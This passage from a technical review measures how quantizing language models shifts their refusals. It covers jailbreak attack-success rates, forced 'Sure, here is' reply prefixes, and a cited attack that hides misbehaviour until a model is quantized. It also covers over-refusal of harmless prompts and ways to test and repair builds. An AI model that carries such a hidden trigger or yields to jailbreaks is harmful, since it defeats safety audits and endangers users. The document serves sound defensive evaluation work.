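The 4-bit Llama complied less with jailbreaks, but it also refused 15.2% of the harmless requests that resembled them, up from 9.5%. It seems to have become more likely to refuse jailbreak-like wording, not better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The two Qwen models mostly became more compliant, on both safe and harmful prompts. Kaya did not plan the comparison on harmless jailbreak-style prompts in advance or correct it for multiple tests, so the 5.7-point increase in particular needs replication. For Qwen2.5-3B, the change on XSTest was not statistically significant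 after correction.

No single score of closeness to the unquantized model could have predicted the directions of these shifts. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B lost almost the same amount of likelihood at 4 bits, but only one of them shifted in the forced start. Llama-3.2-3B lost about a quarter as much, but its shift was the largest of the three and in the opposite direction.

Abbas and colleagues also found changes in both directions on XSTest's safe prompts. 4-bit quantization with NF4 raised over-refusal by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and lowered it by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average over all eight models rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%.

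### Errors of the same size in a different pattern

The direction of a shift in refusal may depend on the model or on the particular rounding error. If any error of the same size makes Llama-3.2-3B refuse more, the direction depends on the model, and other 4-bit builds of it should shift the same way. *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024) had already compared the effects of rounding and artificial errors on general ability, where Kaya reports that the two agreed in some model families and differed in others. Kaya repeated the comparison for refusal in the two cases where a 4-bit build had shifted.

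Kaya recorded each weight's rounding error E, the rounded value minus the original. A weight of 0.237 that rounds to 0.20 has an error of −0.037. Each artificial build starts from the original 16-bit weights and adds a modified copy of the errors.

The *mirrored* build reverses the sign of every error, so this weight becomes 0.274 instead of 0.20. A *shuffled* build randomly rearranges the errors within each group of 64 weights. A *Gaussian* build replaces the errors with random noise, scaled so that each row of a weight matrix moves exactly as far in total as under real rounding. The *scaled* builds multiply every error by one half or by two, which turns the example weight into 0.2185 or 0.163.

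As a check, Kaya added the unmodified errors to the 16-bit weights. The resulting models reproduced both shifts (+4.8 and −10.7 points), and their likelihood matched that of the real 4-bit builds to within 0.001 nats.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B: NLL rise | Qwen2.5-3B: shift | Llama-3.2-3B: NLL rise | Llama-3.2-3B: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | 0.131 | −3.0 | 0.061 | +3.7 |
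| Shuffled, 1 | 0.166 | +2.7 | 0.067 | −7.3 |
| Shuffled, 2 | 0.180 | −1.8 | 0.066 | −1.0 |
| Shuffled, 3 | 0.155 | +0.9 | 0.069 | −6.0 |
| Gaussian, 1 | 0.168 | +2.0 | 0.067 | +6.5 |
| Gaussian, 2 | 0.138 | +1.1 | 0.065 | +0.3 |
| Gaussian, 3 | 0.178 | −2.5 | 0.061 | +0.8 |
| Half size | 0.033 | +2.7 | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| Double size | 0.855 | +10.7 | 0.224 | −17.8 |

Two artificial Llama builds provide the clearest evidence against likelihood as a predictor of refusal. The first shuffled build and the first Gaussian build both raised the NLL by 0.067 nats, but compliance fell by 7.3 points in one and rose by 6.5 points in the other.

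The six random builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, neither distinguishable from zero, while the mirrored errors pushed both models the opposite way from the real ones. Kaya concludes that each shift comes from the specific rounding error. The evidence for this is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B, because all three shuffled Llama builds lowered compliance, by 4.8 points on average. That is nearly half the real shift, and Kaya estimates that up to a third of the real shift does not reverse when the errors do. The MXFP4 error in Llama-3.2-3B is also almost unrelated to the default error (a median cosine of 0.07), yet it lowered compliance even more. Llama-3.2-3B may therefore have some lean toward refusal that doesn't depend on the specific error, but six random draws per model are too few to tell how much.

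Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found the same dependence on the pattern of errors in a different trained behaviour. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for pandas by fine-tuning it on number sequences written by a copy of the model that already preferred them (subliminal learning). At 16 bits, the model named the panda as its favourite animal with a probability of about 55%. Two 4-bit methods whose errors matched in size to within 4% moved this probability in opposite directions, to about 64% (HQQ) and 29% (NF4). Shuffling the HQQ errors within their groups left the preference at anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength. When Masud and Shefa instilled the preference with text that openly mentioned pandas, it varied about five times less under the same treatment. Developers train refusal openly, so it may be closer to this more stable preference,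 which would fit the smaller shifts that Kaya measured.

### Half the error, a quarter of the loss

When Kaya scaled the real errors, the shift grew almost in proportion, at about +4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 in Llama-3.2-3B. Likelihood loss grew faster than the errors. In Qwen2.5-3B, halving the errors cut the loss to less than a quarter, from 0.144 to 0.033 nats, while the shift fell only from +6.2 to +2.7 points.

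This matches Felicio's finding that token flips scale with the square root of KL divergence. If refusals respond like token choices, halving the rounding error halves the change in refusal and quarters the KL divergence.

The half-size Llama build is the most troubling example. Its compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points (p = 0.002), but its NLL rose by only 0.005 nats, or 0.5% in perplexity, which Kaya thinks a perplexity check would probably miss. For comparison, llama.cpp's Q6_K build of the larger Llama 3, which few users would hesitate to run, raised perplexity on Wikipedia by 0.3%.

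The loss at half scale was 0.005 nats, even smaller than the 0.0095 that the square rule predicts (a quarter of 0.038). The direction of the errors probably explains the difference, because the mirrored build lost 0.061 nats, and reversing the errors would not change a loss that depended only on their squares. A curve through the real build (a = 1) and the mirrored build (a = −1) is −0.0115a + 0.0495a², where a is the scale of the error. At a = ½ it gives 0.0066, close to the measured loss. The negative first term means that the first-order effect of the Llama rounding error is to make the original's replies slightly more likely, which offsets part of the loss from the squared term.

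No quantizer produces a build with exactly half the default error, so this result is a reason for caution about the score, not a measurement of any released file. It is also reassuring about 8-bit builds, whose grid is about sixteen times finer than a 4-bit grid. If 8-bit errors had the same effect relative to their size, they would change Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by about half a point, too little for any of these tests to detect.

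These likelihood figures all come from harmless replies that the original model wrote, which favours that model. Kaya computed neither KL divergence nor likelihood on refusals. The study therefore shows that likelihood on ordinary text can miss a change in refusal, but not whether a score on harmful prompts would have detected it.

### Why audits disagree

Kaya attributes the conflicting audits to each build having its own rounding error, so two careful testers can get different answers about the same model at the same number of bits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the default, AWQ and GPTQ builds all use 4.50 bits per weight, but their shifts were −10.3, +1.0 and −5.2. Abbas and colleagues found a sharper difference in SmolLM2-1.7B, which refused more with LLM.int8() but 18.5 points less with NF4.

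llama.cpp's Q4_K_M builds did better. They shifted neither Qwen2.5-3B (−1.2 points) nor Llama-3.2-3B (+2.5), which agrees with Kadadekar's finding that this format hardly moved refusal. Its extra bits do not explain the result for Qwen2.5-3B, because the build with groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight and did shift. Both studies cover small models only, and Kaya found nothing that predicts which builds will shift.

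The choice of prompts also matters. Qwen2.5-3B shifted only when the start of its reply was forced, and Llama-3.2-3B shifted only when it was free. When Kaya began the replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", Llama's drop in compliance disappeared. Testing few prompts and reporting the largest effect also inflates results. On the 200 exploratory prompts, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B was 10.0 points more compliant than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction.

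Prasad and Pal found 4-bit AWQ mostly harmless. Attack success stayed level or fell in seven of their nine models, and the clear failure was SmolLM3-3B, where it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. In Kadadekar's audit, refusal rates changed by up to 57 points among the AWQ, GPTQ and 2- to 3-bit GGUF builds. Differences in rounding error can explain part of this disagreement, but the largest shift Kaya measured in any ordinary format was 16 points by the judge's labels and 19 by the human labels. Changes three times as large are more likely to involve a defective file, a change of serving software or a poor refusal detector.

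Abbas and colleagues work out how a detector can invent an effect. Let π be a model's true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the detector catches, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The measured rate is

s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π)

If s and c are the same for the original and the build, a detector that does better than chance can shrink a real change in refusal rate but cannot create or reverse one. If s or c differs, the detector can create a false change or reverse a real one. Suppose both models refuse 80% of prompts and the detector never mistakes compliance for refusal. If it catches 90% of the original's refusals but only 80% of the build's, because rounding has changed the usual phrasing, the measured refusal rates are 72% and 64%, an 8-point drop even though the true rates are equal.

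The error was smaller in their own data. A phrase search that they had corrected for curly apostrophes and late refusals found that 4-bit quantization lowered refusal by 4.7 points across the eight models. After they calibrated the search against two human annotators, the drop was 3.6 points. Harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points, because some of the lost refusals became replies that were neither refusals nor harmful. The calibration relies on 100 labelled replies and on the assumption that, among replies the automatic tools label alike, humans would find harm equally often at both precisions. If the true rate of harm within those groups were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the rise in harmful compliance would disappear.

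## KL divergence on harmful prompts and other measures closer to refusal

Kaya measured likelihood on harmless replies, and most published KL divergences come from Wikipedia or general-purpose prompts. The obvious next step is to measure KL divergence on harmful prompts and check whether it follows the change in refusal across many builds. Apparently nobody has published such a check, and searches of arXiv found no study that compares the two across a set of builds using any kind of text. The evidence for or against KL divergence as a predictor of refusal is therefore indirect.

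### The nearest evidence

Helcig and colleagues added noise of increasing strength to models and compared the resulting KL divergence with accuracy on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval. Every model kept its original accuracy while the divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. The same design would work for refusal if it also included real rounding errors. Random noise has no consistent direction, and in Kaya's experiments it changed refusal by about zero on average, while real rounding errors changed it by up to 16 points. A study that used only noise would probably overstate how stable refusal is.

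Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the closest published comparison in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*. They made four versions of Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights and activations, using the same method each time and changing only the quantity it minimised.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 7.23 | 68.25% | 62.6% |
| Minimising squared error | 8.37 | 62.21% | 57.2% |
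| Minimising KL divergence | 8.28 | 62.33% | 58.0% |
| Minimising KL over likely tokens only | 8.29 | 62.78% | 57.5% |
| Minimising their own loss | 8.41 | 62.73% | 60.1% |

The build trained to minimise KL divergence has the lowest perplexity of the four, but it lost 4.6 points on SafetyBench, while the build with the highest perplexity lost 2.5. This is weak evidence about refusal, because SafetyBench consists of 11,435 multiple-choice questions on topics such as privacy, illegal acts and physical health, and a model can pick the safe answer there and still comply when a user asks for help with the unsafe one. The comparison also doesn't include KL divergences for the finished builds.

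### How to measure KL divergence on refusals

A tester would have the original model answer each harmful prompt, then feed the prompt and that answer to both the original and quantized models and compute the KL divergence at every position of the answer. Pinsker's inequality applies directly to these values, but not to an average over Wikipedia.

The measurement is fast because the quantized build only has to process answers the original model has already generated. At the speeds llama.cpp lists for an 8-billion-weight model, processing 450 answers of 300 tokens takes under three minutes, while generating them takes about half an hour. Processing only the first 32 tokens of each answer takes about 18 seconds, plus the time for the prompts. The original model generates its answers once, and every later build can reuse them.

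The tester should sum the divergence over the opening tokens of each answer, because averaging over the whole answer would dilute a change there. Confident refusals produce very small divergences, so the tester should also compute them carefully. When Yang and colleagues compared a model running with its cache against the same model recomputing everything, PyTorch's usual function misstated the KL divergence by more than 600% in both 32-bit and ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Computing it from the logits kept the error below 0.05%.

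Even on harmful prompts, KL divergence doesn't show whether a quantized build refuses more or less often than the original. Suppose the original opens with a refusal 90% of the time. A stricter build that does so 99% of the time has a divergence of 0.144 nats at that token, and a build that does so only 67% of the time, losing about a quarter of the refusals, has 0.146. The tester can find the direction of the change in the same pass over the text by also adding up the probability that each model gives to refusing openings such as "I can't" and "I'm sorry". This sum would miss refusals that come later in the reply, and nobody seems to have tested it against full replies on a large set of builds.

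### Quantizers that aim at the aligned model

Most quantizers minimise some distance between the quantized model's output and the original's. Wee and colleagues add a second reference, the pre-trained model before instruction and safety training. They called the method Alignment-Aware Quantization in November 2025 and later renamed it Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ).

At each position of the calibration text, CAQ compares three next-token distributions: those of the aligned model, the pre-trained model and the build. It then selects two sets of 500 tokens. The first holds the tokens that the aligned model considers most likely, and the second holds the tokens whose probability differs most between the aligned and pre-trained models. After rescaling the probabilities within each set to sum to 1, it computes

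L = KL(aligned ‖ build), over the likely tokens − α × KL(pre-trained ‖ build), over the differing tokens

with α = 0.75. The first term shrinks as the build approaches the aligned model. The minus sign lowers the loss as the build moves away from the pre-trained model. This compensates for a weakness of ordinary KL divergence, which barely penalises a build for giving probability back to tokens that safety training had almost eliminated.

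CAQ tunes the rotations and scalings it applies before rounding. Without rounding, these would cancel exactly, so the tuning can only change the rounding errors and cannot teach the model new behaviour.

The loss is flawed because it rewards a build for overshooting the aligned model. Suppose a response has only two possible openings, and the aligned model refuses with probability 0.90 and the pre-trained model with 0.50. At α = 0.75, a build that copies the aligned model exactly has a loss of 0 − 0.75 × 0.511 = −0.38. A build that refuses 99% of the time has a loss of 0.144 − 0.75 × 1.614 = −1.07, which is lower. The same happens at α = 1, where Wee and colleagues claim to prove that an exact copy is the best possible result. The loss also has no lower limit, so it is unsurprising that two simpler versions broke down at α = 1, with perplexities of about 69,000 and 210,000. Restricting the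 second term to the differing tokens kept perplexity at 8.43.

The table compares CAQ with ordinary methods, all using 4 bits for weights and activations. QuaRot, SpinQuant and OSTQuant rotate the values before rounding them, and CAQ builds on OSTQuant.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: perplexity / SafetyBench | Llama-2-7B: perplexity / SafetyBench | Qwen2-7B: perplexity / SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, 16-bit | 6.14 / 50.3 | 5.47 / 42.7 | 7.13 / 61.9 |
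| Aligned, 16-bit | 7.23 / 62.6 | 6.94 / 50.0 | 7.60 / 69.4 |
| GPTQ | 60.80 / 36.6 | 3,251 / 35.7 | 5,025 / 36.9 |
| QuaRot | 8.81 / 54.8 | 7.67 / 47.1 | 8.43 / 65.2 |
| SpinQuant | 8.57 / 54.9 | 7.68 / 48.2 | 8.41 / 65.6 |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 / 57.5 | 7.28 / 48.9 | 8.18 / 66.5 |
| CAQ | 8.41 / 60.1 | 7.56 / 49.7 | 8.23 / 66.8 |

Among the ordinary methods that Wee and colleagues tested, including plain rounding and DuQuant, the method with the lower perplexity also had the higher SafetyBench score in 38 of 40 pairs compared on the same model. Wee and colleagues nevertheless read their results as showing that perplexity and safety diverge. Only CAQ breaks the pattern, with slightly higher perplexity than OSTQuant but a higher safety score on all three models. So perplexity ranked these builds well except when a method optimised for something else.

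CAQ's advantage over OSTQuant is 2.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 on Llama-2-7B and 0.3 on Qwen2-7B. The two smaller gains are no larger than the differences that incidental choices produce. When Wee and colleagues varied the number of differing tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, the score moved between 57.0 and 60.1 without a steady trend at the low end, and they chose the value with the highest score. For refusal itself, they report AdvBench results on Qwen2-7B, where CAQ did best of the methods compared. The calibration text was 128 samples of WikiText-2, so it is hard to see how the loss would target refusals in particular.

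The method takes only slightly longer than OSTQuant, at about 26 minutes compared with 22 to tune Llama-2-7B on one graphics processor. However, the method needs the pre-trained model, which some developers never release.

*Q-realign* (2026) includes harmful prompts directly in its objective. It trains a simple classifier to separate the model's activations on harmless and harmful inputs. During quantization, it keeps the activations on harmless inputs close to the original model's and pushes those on harmful inputs further from the classifier's boundary. As with CAQ, the objective doesn't limit this push to the original model's level of caution, so a tester would want to check the quantized model for over-refusal.

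### Repair after quantization

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, train a finished quantized build to recover some of its refusal. They run each prompt through the original model and the build, then use direct preference optimisation to make the build favour the original's reply over its own. To protect general ability, they update only the most important weights, which they find by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the loss. By default they update the top 60% and reselect them every 1,000 steps. They round the updates to the build's own format.

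The table gives the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The original's rate was 0.3%.

| Bits per weight | Q-resafe | AWQ | LLM-QAT | AQLM | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6% | 10.5% | 15.1% | 17.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 17.4% | 16.9% | 18.5% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 29.5% | 25.4% | 28.6% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 38.6% | 36.9% | 40.1% | 82.0% |

The system prompt made this an unfavourable setting by telling the model to "make sure you always execute users' instructions". The table also mixes the effects of rounding and fine-tuning, because AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA all fine-tune the model, here on ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset. QLoRA's rate is almost the same at 8 bits as at 4, so most of its loss of refusal at those widths probably comes from the fine-tuning. Replacing the benign conversations with ten harmful examples raised the 4-bit LLM-QAT build's rate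 from 16.9% to 71.2%.

Chen and colleagues measured general ability with GPT-4's scores on MT-Bench. The 4-bit build scored 6.4 before repair and 7.1 after, above the original model's 6.65, so the training did more than undo the rounding. A repaired build like this is safer but may be no closer to the original, and the repair could therefore look like a failure on a distance metric. Because MT-Bench contains no safe prompts that look dangerous, a good score does not rule out over-refusal.

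The repair took 1.2 GPU-hours and reached an attack success rate of 2.4%. Ordinary preference training of a QLoRA build reached the same rate in 3.8 hours. Updating only the top 20% of weights took half an hour but left the rate at 13.9%.

For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the training and kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. They tested this version under sampling settings chosen to weaken refusals. At the setting where AWQ did worst, attack success was 25.1% for the original model, 42.4% for the 4-bit build and 25.0% for the protected build. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses a similar method and reports that the protected builds resist harmful instructions better than plain AWQ and often better than the original, with large gains in Korean and Arabic. It keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits. With the rest at 4 bits,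 the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, so the file is larger than an ordinary 8-bit one. It therefore makes sense to compare the protected build with an 8-bit build before choosing it.

### A screen based on how refusals begin

Kadadekar proposes a cheap way to decide which builds need a full safety test. His Refusal Template Stability Index compares the refusals of a build with those of its baseline on four features: the share that begin with the most common opening, the rate of distinct openings, how evenly the replies spread over those openings, and the average length of a refusal. Builds that lost refusals tended to use more varied openings and write longer refusals. The index is a weighted sum,

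RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

where φ is the size of the change in a feature, rescaled so that the smallest change among the builds in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. Each weight is proportional to the feature's correlation with the loss of refusals. If the weights sum to 1, a build whose features all moved a tenth of the way from the smallest change to the largest scores 0.10, which is Kadadekar's cut-off for low risk.

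At that cut-off, 23 of the 45 quantized builds in his audit counted as low risk. The other 22 went to testing, including all ten that he had listed as keeping their quality scores while refusing less often. With only ten such builds, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate still extends down to 72%.

Kadadekar reports the result on the same builds he used to set the weights and the cut-off. He refitted the weights 45 times, leaving out one build each time, and got the same result. But each refit still included other builds of the same model, and the cut-off stayed at 0.10. Leaving out a whole model at a time would be a harder test. He says the index needs recalibrating for other software.

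A much simpler rule does about as well on this data. Testing every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K build would mean testing 23 builds and would catch all ten. Like the index, this rule was chosen with hindsight. Its success also makes it less clear what the index detected, because the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in different software from their baselines, and a change of chat template could alter how refusals begin.

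Kadadekar compared the index with screens that used one feature each. The rate of distinct openings found nine of the ten builds, while the change in refusal rate found only eight. The second result is odd because every build on the list qualified by losing at least 10 points of refusal. The refusal-rate screen flagged 23 builds, so it must have ranked 15 unlisted builds above the two it missed. Only 13 unlisted builds are AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S or Q2_K files, and the judge found changes of no more than 2.7 points in all the others. The screen must therefore have used different refusal counts from those that define the list, or lacked counts for some builds. It may have lacked them for Mistral-7B's AWQ and GPTQ builds, which have no judged refusal rate in the technical report. Excluding those two would leave exactly eight listed builds, but this explanation is a guess.

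Either way, the comparison gives no evidence that the wording of refusals predicts their loss better than counting them does. The index also saves little work, because a tester can skip the judging but still has to run the build on harmful prompts to collect the openings.

### A diagnostic for cache quantization

Xu and colleagues designed a diagnostic for choosing a repair when a rounded key-value cache damages refusal. It depends on whether a few channels with wide ranges are ruining the precision of the others. The tester first rounds the cache of one layer at a time, on at least 50 harmful prompts, to find the layer where rounding flips the most refusals. In that layer, the tester then compares a single rounding step for the whole layer with a separate step for each channel, and computes the Per-Channel Reduction:

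PCR = 1 − (refusal flip rate with separate steps) / (refusal flip rate with one step)

If one step flips 10 of 20 refusals and separate steps flip 2, PCR is 80%.

When PCR is above 70% and few layers are affected, Xu and colleagues recommend giving each group of 64 channels its own quantization step. Between 30% and 70%, they also keep the worst layer at 16 bits, and below 30% they keep the critical layers at 16 bits. When PCR is high but many layers are affected, they combine the two repairs. The diagnostic identified the right repair for nine models and for a held-out model from another family. The full procedure takes about 35 GPU-minutes and recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals.

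The second step needs only 20 prompts, but the scan produces 32 × 50 = 1,600 replies for Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. That is three times as many as running all of AdvBench once. Twenty prompts are too few when flips are rare, as they were in Gemma-2-9B, because PCR is then a ratio of very small counts. Xu and colleagues therefore add prompts whenever the confidence interval for PCR crosses one of the boundaries.

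A developer can use the diagnostic to choose which repair to try, but it requires refusal flips as input, so it cannot replace a refusal test. Xu and colleagues also examined the share of proposed tokens that the larger model accepts in speculative decoding, which some servers already record. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the larger model and a 4-bit cache, the refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero, while the acceptance rate of 23.5% still looked normal.

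### What a direct test costs

The most reliable method is to run the original and the build on the same harmful prompts and count the changes. Pairing makes this cheaper than comparing two separate refusal rates. Score each prompt −1 if the build lost a refusal, +1 if it gained one and 0 if the label stayed the same. The average score is the net shift. The average of the squared scores is the churn, because both −1 and +1 square to 1. The variance of a score is therefore churn − shift², and over n prompts

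standard error of the shift = √((churn − shift²) / n)

A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a shift that is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × (churn − shift²) / shift²

For a shift of 5 points with 10% churn, this is 7.84 × (0.10 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 = 7.84 × 39, or about 306 prompts. In a typical result, the build would lose about 23 refusals and gain about 8. If the tester used different prompts for the two models and the refusal rate fell from 90% to 85%, they would need about 680 prompts per model for the same power.

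| Shift to detect | 5% churn | 10% churn | 20% churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | not possible | about 70 | about 150 |
| 5 points | about 150 | about 310 | about 620 |
| 2 points | about 970 | about 1,950 | about 3,910 |

The net shift can't exceed the churn, so a 10-point shift is impossible at 5% churn. The formula is rough when n is small or nearly all the changes go one way, and in those cases an exact test on the two counts is better.

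Churn can only be estimated before the test, using earlier measurements. In Kaya's three models, it was 3% to 10% for 8-bit builds and about twice that at 4 bits. With 562 prompts and the 18.5% churn of the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, Kaya had a good chance of detecting only shifts of about 5 points or more, so a build that passed could still have shifted by 3 or 4 points.

At llama.cpp's speed for an 8-billion-weight model, 300 replies of 300 tokens take about 21 minutes. Adding a set of safe prompts doubles the time, but is worth doing because a test with only harmful prompts would miss a rise in refusals of safe ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B's refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, while it stopped refusing 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had refused before. The original and an 8-bit control like Kaya's each need one run per model, after which each further build takes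 about 40 minutes, plus the judge's time. Larger prompt sets, longer replies or slower hardware increase the time in proportion.

The test prompts should resemble the build's real use. In conversations that built up to a harmful request over several turns, Qwen-2.5-7B with a 4-bit cache lost 75% of its refusals and Mistral-7B lost none, although Mistral had lost 15.2% on AdvBench's single requests. The tester also has to run the file that users will receive. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues (2024) in which an attacker builds a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantizes it.

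Testing many builds will also produce false alarms, because at the 5% level about one in twenty builds with no real shift will appear to have one. Rerunning the flagged builds on new prompts takes another 21 minutes per build and removes most of these false alarms.
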